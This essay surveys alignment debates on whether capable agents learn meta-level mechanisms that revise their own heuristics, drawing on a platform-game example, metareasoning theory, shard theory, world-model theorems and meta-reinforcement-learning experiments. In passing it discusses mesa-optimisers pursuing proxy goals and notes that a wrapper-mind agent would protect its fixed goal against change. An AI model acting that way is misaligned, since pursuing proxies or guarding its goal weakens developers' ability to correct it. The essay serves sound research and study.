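# Whether capable agents develop meta-level mechanisms that revise their own heuristics

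## Background: heuristics, distribution shift and meta-level control

An agent that has learned to play a platform game will usually jump when a projectile comes at it. In a new level, the jump button might also fire a shot. Jumping would still clear the projectile, but the shot would smash a vase that the player must not break. A rule that worked throughout training would now lose the agent points, so the agent would need some way to deal with its own rule.

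A *heuristic* is a learned rule that produces a particular response when certain features of the situation are present. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, disagree about whether sufficiently capable agents also acquire a *meta-level mechanism*, a learned process that has the agent's own heuristics as inputs or outputs and can select, suppress, rewrite, replace or redirect them. An agent with only fixed heuristics tends to fail clumsily in unfamiliar situations. Revising them may keep an agent competent there, and that competence will serve whatever standard guides the revisions.

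Much of the argument took place in forum posts. In one of them, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Thane Ruthenis imagines someone playing a platform game in which the buttons change function from level to level. He labels the whole account "highly speculative".

### Five things that could happen to the jump rule

Suppose the player is standing beside a vase when an enemy fires, and the agent has already seen that jumping makes the player shoot. The mildest remedy is *selection*, in which the mechanism switches to another rule the agent already has that fits the situation, such as "step back from approaching objects". *Suppression* only disables the jump rule and leaves the decision to the remaining rules. If none of them covers projectiles, the player stands still and gets hit, which may or may not be worse than breaking the vase.

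*Rewriting* changes the rule itself, for instance to "jump when a projectile comes, unless a vase is in the line of fire". The change lasts, so the next projectile requires no new intervention. *Generation* produces a rule the agent never had, such as "when an enemy hovers at the height of your jump, jump and shoot it, unless the ceiling has spikes". If the new rule is used in place of an old one, the result is replacement. A *heuristic generator* is a meta-level mechanism that produces new heuristics at run time for situations the agent has no rule for.

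*Retargeting* means using an existing heuristic or planner for a different goal without rebuilding it. For example, the jump rule includes the skill of timing a leap against a moving object, which works as well for hitting a flying enemy as for avoiding a missile.

A mechanism that only selects or suppresses heuristics can run on a crude signal, such as recent damage. Rewriting them takes more than that, because a rule can be altered in countless ways and most changes make it worse. Ruthenis argues that an agent cannot know which adjustments to make without knowing their purpose, so an agent that adapts its rules in ways training did not specify must contain a goal of its own. The step from having a standard for judging rules to having a goal is large, and much of the later dispute over goals is about that step.

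### How training builds the rule, and how a new level breaks it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its actions. The score comes from the *outer objective*, which here might be points for finishing levels. The usual method for training a neural network is gradient descent. After a batch of play, the algorithm calculates whether increasing or decreasing each of the network's numerical weights slightly would have made the better-scoring actions more likely, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this process, perhaps millions of times. The connections that led from "small fast object ahead" to "press jump" contributed to good scores, so they grow stronger. The forum overview *Shard Theory* describes this as the circuit becoming more likely to trigger again on similar inputs.

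This is *greedy optimisation*, which is training or selection that keeps whatever small change improves performance now, regardless of its later effects. Natural selection is the other standard example.

Training does not check why a rule worked. If the exit always lies to the right, "move right" will correlate with high scores and training will strengthen it. Rightward motion is then a *proxy*, meaning something that correlated with a high score in training but is not the outer objective. Quintin Pope, a researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP, makes the same distinction for language models. GPT-4's training minimised its error in predicting text, but in his view that describes the training and gives no reason to think the model has low prediction error as a goal.

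*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now meets. It can undermine either a rule's trigger or its response. If the new level draws its projectiles as slow blue bubbles, the trigger may never fire, and the player walks into them. In the case of the shooting jump, the trigger still works, but the response has different consequences. This second failure is worse because nothing in the rule's inputs shows that anything is wrong.

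More gradient descent would probably repair either fault eventually, but developers often run a trained network with its weights frozen. The network can then adapt only through *in-context learning*, which means adapting to new information within an episode or text without changing the weights. The agent sees a vase break, its memory of the episode changes, and a minute later it acts differently. Any mechanism that revises a frozen network's heuristics at run time has to work this way.

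### Telling a mechanism from one more rule

An observer could easily mistake an additional heuristic for a mechanism that suppresses the jump rule. For example, training may have included some levels where jumping shoots, and the agent may have learned "if jumping shoots and a vase is near, step back", a heuristic with a longer condition than the jump rule.

An experimenter can separate the two by testing the control on a combination that never came up in training, such as a level where *ducking* fires the shot. A patch for jumping does nothing there, but a meta-level mechanism should start to hold back the ducking rule after one or two vases break, because it acts on many rules and does not depend on earlier training with this one in this condition. The experimenter can also test whether the control responds to a change in a rule's results by switching the shot off halfway through a level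 where jumping fires it. A mechanism that responds to results will give the jump rule its influence back, while a heuristic keyed to the look of the level will keep suppressing harmless jumps.

One of Ruthenis's examples is a borderline case. Game levels vary in how high the player can jump, so the agent measures how high it can jump at the start of each level and adjusts all its movement rules to match. This changes many rules and depends on the facts of the level. But jump height is a single number, and training can supply one procedure that covers every value, so the agent has no way to handle a new kind of change. Ruthenis calls this "trivial meta-learning". It seems best to treat the test as a matter of degree, with this agent low on the scale.

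Passing the test is also weak evidence about what is inside the network. A big enough table of rules could cover any short list of test levels, so the test needs many untrained combinations. An agent might also pass by going around its rules. *General-purpose search* is a process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it, and a *planner* is the part of an agent that runs such a search over its model of the world. A planner could simulate the jump, predict the broken vase and have the player step back. If its plan only outweighs the jump rule at the moment of action, the planner has competed with that heuristic without operating on it.

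A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may well be a proxy for the one it was trained on. The term only partly overlaps with "meta-level mechanism". For example, a simple gate that weakens whichever rule was applied just before some damage is a meta-level mechanism that does no search, so it is not a mesa-optimiser.

### When a computation is worth its cost

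The idea that an agent should manage its own reasoning is decades older than this debate. *Selecting Computations* (2012) credits Matheson with noting, in 1968, that decision theory could govern the choice of what to compute as well as the choice of what to do. The first is the metalevel problem, the second the object-level one. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, developed the theory on which most later work builds. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as

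$$VOC(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here *b* is the agent's current belief state, *c* is a computation it could run, *b′* is a belief state it might hold afterwards, *P* is the probability of that result, and *U* is the utility of an action. The value of a computation is the agent's estimate of the best action's utility after the computation, averaged over the possible results, minus its current estimate of the best action's utility and a penalty for the time or energy spent. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and when no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

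Suppose that in the game, stepping back earns 5 points, and jumping earns 10 if the shot hits nothing and 2 if it breaks the vase. If the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely, jumping earns 6 on average, so it would jump. If it first worked out where the shot would go, it would jump for 10 half the time and step back for 5 the other half, an average of 7.5. The computation improves the decision by 1.5 points, so it is worth running if the time it takes loses the agent one point, but not if it loses two. If stepping back earned only 1 point, jumping would be best wherever the shot went, so the computation could not change the decision and would only lose the agent points.

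The formula as written assumes that the agent acts after one computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the fuller definition, in which the agent continues optimally after the first computation. The difference matters when two computations are useless separately but valuable together. However, the fuller value is intractable in general, as *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes, so programs often use the one-computation version. This approximation can still work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it to choose search steps in the board game Othello. They showed that its underlying assumption does not hold in general, but their program still soundly beat a standard search program that examined many more positions with the same evaluation function.

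There is a limit to how much meta-level control could be worth having. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the ideal course of deliberation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. In a platform game, an agent that checked every rule before each jump would react too slowly to survive for long. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because the agent reaches the same answer after more computation, though some metareasoning can do better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

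Russell and Subramanian conclude that designers should seek the best program a machine can run across all the situations it will face, rather than the best deliberation in each decision. They call this bounded optimality. This wider scope suits the revision of heuristics. Choosing which computation to run is close to selecting or suppressing a heuristic, and *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) applied metareasoning to nearly that problem, deciding when a puzzle-solving program should use a heuristic that takes time to compute. Rewriting a heuristic is different because the benefit recurs. Rewriting the jump rule may take more effort than this one vase is worth but still be worthwhile over the next fifty projectiles, and a calculation limited to the present decision would miss that benefit.

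### Shards and wrapper-minds

Metareasoning theory describes how an agent ought to manage its thinking, but not what trained agents will actually be like. Debate on that question centers on two opposing pictures, which the AXRP interviewer presented to Pope as a choice between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

The mishmash is shard theory, which Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain then credits and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Many such reinforcement events build a *shard*, an influence on decisions that certain contexts activate. A person's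 values are a collection of shards. *Shard Theory* allows that in a large network some shards could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, and suggests that this might explain why people act against their own better judgement. In the game, a dodging shard and a vase-protecting shard would both be active as the missile came in, and their relative strength in that context would determine what the agent did. Shard theory also includes a planner, which the active shards push towards one plan or another, so a shard-like agent could revise its heuristics, though without a single fixed standard for all the revisions.

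The opposite extreme is the *wrapper-mind*, an agent whose whole cognition is organised around pursuing one fixed goal. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described this structure in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* in order to question it. A goal-directed outer loop wraps around the agent's abilities and decides which to use and when. If the agent wins at chess, its chess routine explains the win, and a goal such as "maximise paperclips" contributes nothing to the play. The loop directs the abilities, but nothing the agent learns while using them can alter the goal. The game player, for example, would have a fixed aim, perhaps collecting coins, and could use any of its heuristics to pursue it. Nostalgebraist objects that people have very general abilities and no such wrapper, since their goals change and they often welcome the change. He grants that an agent which already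 had a wrapper would protect its goal, but he doesn't think this is a reason to expect natural selection or gradient descent to produce a wrapper.

Many views fall between these two extremes. One reader replied to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* that learning systems have something like a spread of possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and shifts as new situations come up. Ruthenis describes an agent that starts as a bundle of heuristics, among which a planner develops in stages. Ruthenis expects the planner to take over eventually. The presence of a meta-level mechanism does not by itself show which picture is right. A wrapper-mind must have one, because its outer loop selects among abilities, but an agent with no fixed goal could also have one, or several local ones.

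### Useful, and findable

People in this debate tend to conflate whether a mechanism that revises heuristics would be useful to an agent with whether training would produce one. The evidence on each question has to be assessed separately.

Russell and Wefald wrote the Othello program's meta-level control themselves, so its victories show that such control can help, but not whether a learning process would develop it. De Sabbata and colleagues came closer to testing that second question. They trained two language models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a reward that favoured reasoning that made the right answer likelier and penalised its length. The models used 23 and 32 per cent fewer tokens (words and word fragments) than models trained by a standard method that rewards only correct answers, with equal or slightly better accuracy. The reductions were largest on easy questions. Training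 can therefore instil some control over when to reason. But the researchers built the length penalty into the reward, and deciding how long to reason is a much more limited ability than revising a heuristic.

Training can also fail to produce a mechanism that would be useful later. If the jump button behaves normally in every training level, an agent that can revise its jump rule scores the same there as one that cannot. Greedy optimisation therefore does not favour building this ability for that rule alone, even if the ability would save many vases later.

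## Why varied environments would require new heuristics at run time

Instead of training levels in which the jump button never changes, Thane Ruthenis considers levels that vary so much that the agent cannot store a rule for each. He makes the argument in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, mostly during a long exchange with a critic in the comments. It goes roughly like this:

1. The agent often meets situations for which it has no ready rule, and training scores how well it does in them.
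2. Its memory is too small to hold a rule for every situation it may meet.
3. Any fixed set of rules that does fit will therefore fail somewhere.
4. So an agent that does well in all these situations must derive new rules at run time, which takes a heuristic generator.
5. After a shift, some old rules will still trigger and produce the wrong response. The generator must therefore rank above any single heuristic and be able to suppress or edit it.

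The first two premises describe the agent and its environment, and the rest is supposed to follow from them. Whether the generator would work towards the outer objective is a separate dispute. The agent may also need a new heuristic for a situation it dealt with long ago, if more recent experience has since displaced the memory.

Ruthenis uses CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to illustrate the variety he means. Training might move the race into space, replace the keyboard with a real ship's controls, or have the agent win by designing the fastest boat or coaching the best pilot. A rule like "turn left at the buoy" is useless in most of these environments. In all of them, the agent has to work out what winning means and how to do it.

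### How much variety to expect

Few training setups today are that varied, but Ruthenis argues in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* that the real world is. Fixed rules are enough in a limited domain. A calculator, for instance, needs no idea of what good performance is. But nobody can predict a human society by tracking its particles, since the computer would have to be larger than the Earth. An agent has to treat people, stars and governments as whole objects, each with rules of behavior very unlike those for particles. New objects keep turning up even within one subject, such as a newly defined function in mathematics or a facial twitch that gives away a liar.

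An agent that can handle any such domain cannot start with all the heuristics it needs. It has to develop new ones itself, as training developed the original ones. Ruthenis calls this ability universality and concludes that it requires an optimisation process inside the agent, guided by some measure of success.

The argument gives a good reason to expect wide variety, but "any domain" is too strong. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no algorithm can do well on every possible task. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* points out that the theorem assumes all tasks are equally likely, while real tasks share a lot of structure. A generator could therefore work well across the tasks found in our world, but only by relying on regularities in that world.

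### Counting the rules

The memory premise looks strongest when we count the possible levels. Levels might differ in whether the floor is slippery, whether gravity is low, and whether jumping shoots. With 20 independent variations like these, each with two settings, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. With 40 there are about 1.1 trillion, and an agent with a separate rule for each combination would need an enormous memory.

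However, most agents would not need a separate rule for each level. If a slippery floor always means "brake earlier" and low gravity always means "expect a longer jump", an agent can apply both rules together without having stored a rule for the combination. If all the variations were like this, 40 rules, one for each setting, would cover the million levels.

Some variations do interact. For instance, combining the old rules for jumping and shooting does not give a good rule for levels where jumping also shoots. But even if every pair of variations interacted, the agent would need 760 rules, one for each of the four settings of 190 pairs. If every group of three interacted, it would need 9,120. A modest network could store that many. Training could plausibly teach the rules for pairs too, because each level exposes the agent to one of the four settings for every pair.

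The full million matters only if the right response depends on all 20 settings together in a way that no smaller set of rules captures. The argument for a generator is strongest when, in addition, each setting has simple consequences. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page but the best move can depend on the whole board, so working out a move from the rules takes far less memory than storing an answer for every position. If the consequences were as irregular as the responses, a generator would have to rely on trial and error in each new level.

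Ruthenis partly agrees, saying the heuristic for jumping and shooting at once is still a combination of known heuristics, though not a trivial one, and that the agent could work out most of it in its head. The dispute is then about how much work the combining takes. An agent needs no generator if two rules trigger together and add their influence, but if it has to imagine a shot hitting a vase before it knows how to combine them, it is already doing something closer to generation.

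### Running out of memory

If the rules do not fit, the agent might also cope by doing some tasks badly. Turner and colleagues studied this with an agent that starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid. On each trial, a goal appears in one of two outer cells. They limited how much information about its situation the agent could use, then calculated the policy closest to the optimal one within that limit.

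With the goals at opposite edges, one bit is nearly enough, because the agent only needs information on whether to go up or down. With less, it goes towards each goal half the time. With one goal at a corner and the other at a nearer edge, the agent favours the nearer one, and more strongly if that goal appears on 70 per cent of trials. So limited capacity can produce an agent that specialises in one task or one that hedges between tasks. Goals at adjacent corners take more information to handle perfectly than goals at opposite edges, but an agent with very little capacity does better on them because the two tasks have more in common.

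The agent in this model has no way to derive rules at run time, so the results cannot show that training would produce specialisation rather than a generator. They do show that a memory shortage alone doesn't lead to a generator. The argument requires the agent to do well on all levels despite the shortage, but training may only produce an agent that does well on common levels and badly on rare ones.

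### Is "diverse enough" circular?

Ruthenis originally claimed that a sufficiently diverse environment would leave only agents that pursue the outer objective. His critic's more basic complaint was that Ruthenis could dismiss any capable agent that pursued something else by saying its environment had not been diverse enough. The claim would then be true by definition and would predict nothing.

Ruthenis responded by switching to the argument about memory. That was an improvement, but his wording has the same fault. He describes a sufficiently diverse environment as one that forces the optimiser to build a heuristic generator, so by definition no environment could be a counterexample to his claim.

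One way to fix this is to measure diversity without looking at the resulting agent. In principle, a researcher could find the smallest set of fixed rules that reaches a given score on a family of levels and compare its size with what a particular network can store. If the rules do not fit and the network reaches the score anyway, it must be deriving some of its responses at run time. An experiment could test whether real networks are ever in this position. Turner and colleagues propose a related measure, defining a task's complexity as the least information about the situation that an agent must keep to act optimally. They compute it from the task and its optimal policy. But it measures how finely the agent must distinguish situations, not how much memory it needs to store its rules.

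The repaired argument is also narrower, since it shows only that an agent scored on thousands of strange races during training has learned to cope with strange races. The critic notes that the situations outside training are practically unlimited, and feedback covers only a tiny fraction of them. A generator that produces good rules for racing spaceships may produce poor ones for running a hospital.

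### A general way to produce heuristics

Heuristics work because they are specialised, but John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that a general process can produce them. His example is a standard technique called *problem relaxation*, in which you ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer to guide your search on the real one.

If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line. The length of that line is easy to calculate and gives a heuristic for the real maze, which is to explore the places closest to the exit first, other things being equal. The standard search algorithm A* adds this estimate to the distance already walked and explores the place with the lowest total first. If one junction is 9 steps from the start and 5 from the exit in a straight line, and another is 2 steps from the start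 and 10 from the exit, the totals are 14 and 12, so A* explores the second junction first even though it is further from the exit. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimate never exceeds the true distance, and A* will still find the shortest path.

The technique applies to much more than mazes. Someone planning a shopping trip might first consider only when they are free, which rules out most of the week, and then consider which shop is on the way. The resulting heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful for planning a journey between almost any two towns, but not for moderating an online debate.

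So a short, general procedure for generating heuristics exists, which makes Ruthenis's generator at least possible. A network might still not learn one, partly because of the computation that search requires. Programmers who implement relaxation also give the computer an explicit list of constraints, whereas a trained agent would have to get the constraints from its own model of the world and decide which to ignore.

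These heuristics also differ a little from the jump rule, because straight-line distance guides a search while the jump rule directly produces an action. An agent could get a rule like the jump rule by storing the result of a search, such as "at this junction, go north", and following it later without searching again. But relaxation only adds heuristics and doesn't suppress or edit the old ones, so it supports the fourth step of Ruthenis's argument and not the fifth.

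### Does the generator have to outrank the other heuristics?

The critic in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that capable agents need to adapt flexibly, but denies that the mechanism generating new heuristics must sit permanently above the existing ones. An ordinary heuristic could determine when to adapt: if this situation is unfamiliar, stop and think about how to get back to a familiar one. The agent's shards would call the generator as a temporary subroutine, store the heuristics it produced, and carry on as before.

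A heuristic probably calls the generator, but it would need a good trigger. A level where jumping fires a shot can look normal, so the heuristic would have to respond to surprising results as well as strange scenery. That is harder to learn, but it still takes only one heuristic with one response.

The old jump rule is a bigger difficulty. Suppose the generator produces "step back if a vase is in the line of fire". The next missile triggers both rules. If the new rule has more influence, the player steps back and the old rule needs no editing. But the jump rule may be stronger after thousands of successful jumps, in which case the vase breaks even though the agent has worked out what to do. To prevent this, the agent needs a way to give the new rule enough weight or weaken the old one.

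Weakening the old rule would mean changing a heuristic, and the generator could do that even if a heuristic had called it, just as a computer program can call a second program that rewrites the first. Being able to start a process is separate from being able to change things, and Ruthenis's phrase "higher in hierarchy" conflates the two. The argument from need supports a generator and some way for the heuristics it produces to prevail in the situations they were made for. It doesn't show that one process must have standing authority over all the agent's heuristics.

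Ruthenis claims little more than this. He is ambivalent about the generator's structure, which might be a fixed wrapper or an emergent property of many shards, and he expects the truth to be messier than either. The critic expects an agent to learn "heuristics about its heuristics" from ordinary experience. Even the critic's temporary subroutine counts as a meta-level mechanism here, because it outputs heuristics. He and the critic disagree much more about the generator's goal than about whether it would exist.

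### What the theorems prove

The reasoning so far is informal. Several researchers have tried to prove what a sufficiently competent agent must contain, and their results are the most rigorous support for any part of the argument.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. A distribution shift here is an intervention that changes a variable according to its own value, for example by fixing it or flipping it, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Its *regret*, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret is at most δ under every such shift, then its choices alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, with errors bounded by

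$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathbf{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathbf{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta),\qquad \gamma(0)=0$$

Here *P* is the true probability that a variable takes the value *vᵢ* given the values **pa**ᵢ of its direct causes, and *P′* is the reconstructed probability. The bound γ grows linearly with δ when the regret is small. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact for every variable that influences utility. The proof works by gradually changing the mixture of interventions and finding the points where the agent's best decision changes, since these points reveal the probabilities.

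Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting on anyone, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the underlying diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with *all* mixtures of these interventions, and at least some changes in the environment must call for a different policy. The result holds for almost all environments, except some finely tuned ones. The agent's decision also must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which rules out platform games, where each jump changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected that this last assumption could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by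 its title, extends the result to such cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, look at new goals instead of new environments, and here actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent has at least two actions and is deterministic. For every goal made of up to *n* steps, it succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. For *n* greater than 1, its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability, with

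$$|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of 51 steps must encode it to within about 0.11. At 501 steps the bound falls to about 0.03. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which only has to reach a tenth of the best possible success rate, must be accurate to within 0.1 at that length.

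The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. For example, an agent might have to attempt a difficult jump 20 times, after committing to land either at most *k* of the jumps or more than *k*. Its first move shows which it chose. If its choice switches when *k* is around 14, the jump probably succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The same paper shows that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step need not encode any of these probabilities, which fits the idea that a model is necessary for longer tasks but not for immediate reactions.

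Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length *n*.

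Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the environment, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average, which is much closer to how developers test systems.

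### What the theorems leave open

A model of the world is very useful to a heuristic generator, and a good generator probably needs one. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes such a model, which means only that an outsider could work the model out from the agent's choices. They are clear that they do not prove the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning.

An agent could satisfy their proof without having a generator. Nayebi notes that the proof needs only a set of test goals whose number grows with *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, five actions and *n* = 50, that is on the order of 100,000 goals. Cifuentes observes that the best policy for these goals moves mostly at random after its first choice, because with no time limit the agent will eventually reach the right state anyway. So an agent could look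 up its first move in a table of about 100,000 entries and then move mostly at random. An outsider could extract an accurate world model from this agent, although it never derives or revises a heuristic.

In a realistic environment, the table would be far too big to store. This rules it out only if the agent's memory is limited, which the theorems do not establish.

Nayebi's result about memory comes closest to the jump rule. Suppose two levels look identical on the screen, but a bet that wins at least 75 per cent of the time in one wins at most 25 per cent of the time in the other, perhaps because jumping shoots in only one of them. An agent that loses on average 2 per cent of the achievable success on such bets can confuse the two levels in at most 6 per cent of the tested cases. Its memory must therefore track which kind of level it is in. Nayebi compares this to an emotional state that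 influences behaviour across many tasks, but the proof only shows that the agent's memory differs between the levels. The agent could use that difference to revise its jump rule, or to choose between two jump rules it learned in training.

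## How adaptation could grow out of fixed reactions, and what experiments show

Even if a capable agent needs new rules at run time, training has to start from an agent that only has reflexes, and a heuristic generator is too complicated to appear in one step. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Thane Ruthenis describes how a platform-game player could get from reflexes to planning in six stages. He says that the account is highly speculative, that much of it is probably wrong, and that nobody has observed the process.

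### Six stages from reflexes to planning

The agent that measures its jump height at the start of each level is at the earliest stage, where agents adjust their rules in known ways. Ruthenis thinks that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was well past this stage, since it could adapt to a few examples in its input.

In the next stage, the agent revises its rules by trial and error. Suppose that in each level a random movement button also fires a shot, and there are too many such combinations for the agent to memorise a procedure for each. It has to press buttons, see what happens, and keep the changes that help. Ruthenis calls this "live-fire re-training" and compares each change to a training step the agent performs on itself. One sign of this stage would be an agent with frozen weights experimenting with an object it had never met. He admits that this stage is hard to distinguish from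 the previous one, because nobody can say how many combinations are too many to memorise.

The agent may break a vase or die during a trial, so it would do better if it could revise its rules in imagination. To do this, it needs a simple model of how shots, spikes and vases interact. At first, the model can represent the sort of level the agent usually meets rather than the particular room it is in. The agent plays imaginary levels and changes the rules that do badly in them.

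The game may also combine objects in many ways, such as an enemy hiding in a vase or a boss covered in poisoned spikes. An agent that stored every detail of every combination would run out of memory. An agent can avoid this through abstraction, discarding the internal details and keeping only what matters from outside. It might store the enemy in the vase as "a vase that attacks when you come close".

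These descriptions are built from what Ruthenis calls mental primitives, concepts the agent starts with and does not define in terms of anything else. His next milestone is a complete set of primitives, from which the agent could define any object, much as an engineer can build any logic circuit from one type of gate. Such an agent could in principle model environments that have nothing to do with platform games. But even with a complete set, it might never discover simple mathematical functions if they were enormously complicated in terms of its primitives.

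The last stage is planning. Once the model represents the actual room, the agent can use it to test a sequence of actions and try another if the predicted result is bad. This helps most when a small change in the actions greatly changes the outcome, as when the player has to land between two rows of spikes.

Ruthenis thinks that planning consists only of heuristics for using the model and for training other heuristics. If so, training never has to add a fundamentally new kind of part, which makes a gradual path more plausible. The order of the stages is less convincing. A chess program plans very well with a few concepts that its programmers wrote in, so planning in a narrow domain can develop before the set of concepts is complete. Ruthenis hopes that the order doesn't matter much.

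### Why planning might take over

Ruthenis finds it relatively plausible that planning, once it exists, gradually takes over the agent. At first the heuristics have much more influence on what the agent does, but training shifts influence towards whichever component proves more useful. The planner looks for reward wherever it can, which leads the agent into unfamiliar situations. Because the planner can adapt to these and the fixed heuristics can't, training gives it still more influence, and it leads the agent into even less familiar situations. It also becomes able to rewrite more of the heuristics, first in a narrow domain and then in neighbouring ones. Ruthenis sees a precedent in humans, whose planning took them into new environments and created others, such as modern society and its technology.

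Suppose the heuristics succeed in 95 per cent of familiar rooms but only 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while the planner succeeds in 80 per cent of both. If one room in ten is unfamiliar, the heuristics still do better overall, succeeding 87.5 per cent of the time. The planner does better only when more than one room in five is unfamiliar. The feedback loop can start if the planner can lead the agent to that many new rooms and they contain enough reward to be worth visiting.

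But the agent could do better than either by using its heuristics in familiar rooms and its planner elsewhere. With one unfamiliar room in ten, this mixed agent would succeed 93.5 per cent of the time. Training would then favour giving the planner control of unfamiliar rooms and leaving the heuristics in control of familiar ones. The planner would take over completely only if it also became better than the heuristics in familiar rooms, or if the agent had trouble telling familiar rooms from unfamiliar ones. The second condition is quite plausible, as the shooting jump shows.

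The loop also works through training, so once developers freeze the weights, the planner's influence can keep growing only if the planner can already suppress or rewrite heuristics at run time. During training, developers usually choose the levels, which limits how far a planner can lead the agent away from familiar situations.

A rival view holds that the human precedent is misleading, because people's long-term planning is a collection of separate habits they pick up from each other and did not grow out of simpler rules. On this view, a school-leaver compares universities because people of that age do, or because it suits the kind of person they would like to be. Cultures kept the habits that brought success, so the habits look goal-directed even though the person following them is not calculating much. A serious argument for this view is that rewards can come too late to reinforce the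 thoughts that led to them. If you order a cake and it arrives a week later, the pleasure comes far too late to reinforce the thought that made you order it, so it is easier to learn from other people that ordering food brings food.

The evidence for this view is mostly introspective, and people do sometimes make long-term plans that nobody taught them. The view is also about long-term planning, so people could still have flexible ways of getting around a room. But if the view is broadly right, an agent that plays a game alone might never progress from reflexes to long-term planning, however varied the levels, while a system trained on human writing might learn planning habits by imitation without going through the earlier stages.

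### Slow training that produces fast learning

The early stages are easier to test. In 2016, two groups showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can train a network that then learns by itself with its weights frozen, a method called meta-reinforcement learning. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. It kept its state across several episodes in one randomly generated environment, then started a new environment with its state reset.

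Training slowly changed the weights to increase the total reward over all episodes in an environment. A network that spent the first episode exploring could make up the lost reward in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure to explore is implicit, because the objective includes only reward.

Duan and colleagues tested this on slot-machine problems, in which each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. They averaged the results over 1,000 new problems. With five arms and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy that mathematicians designed for such problems, and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same type of network to copy the Gittins strategy, it performed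 as well as the strategy itself. So the network could carry out a better way of learning than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Duan and colleagues also generated small environments with ten states and five actions, where the agent's actions affected what happened next. Over ten episodes the network scored 156.2, ahead of the best hand-designed method at 150.2. Over 100 episodes it scored 1,913.7, behind the best hand-designed method at 1,973.9. Short trials left too little time to estimate everything about the environment, and the researchers think the network did well in them because it stopped exploring sooner.

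Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tried a wider range of tasks. One had eleven arms and five pulls per episode. Nine arms paid 1 point and one paid 5, with the 5-point arm changing between episodes. The last arm paid at most 1 point, and the exact amount identified the 5-point arm. The trained agent had learned to give up immediate reward for this information. It pulled the last arm first and then the 5-point arm four times, for an average total of 20.55 points. An agent that picked one of the other arms at random and stuck with it would average 7.

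In another task, the odds changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent had no cue for which kind of episode it was in. Its choices showed that it gave more weight to recent results when the odds were changing quickly. It was adjusting its own learning rate, which is close to using one heuristic to revise another.

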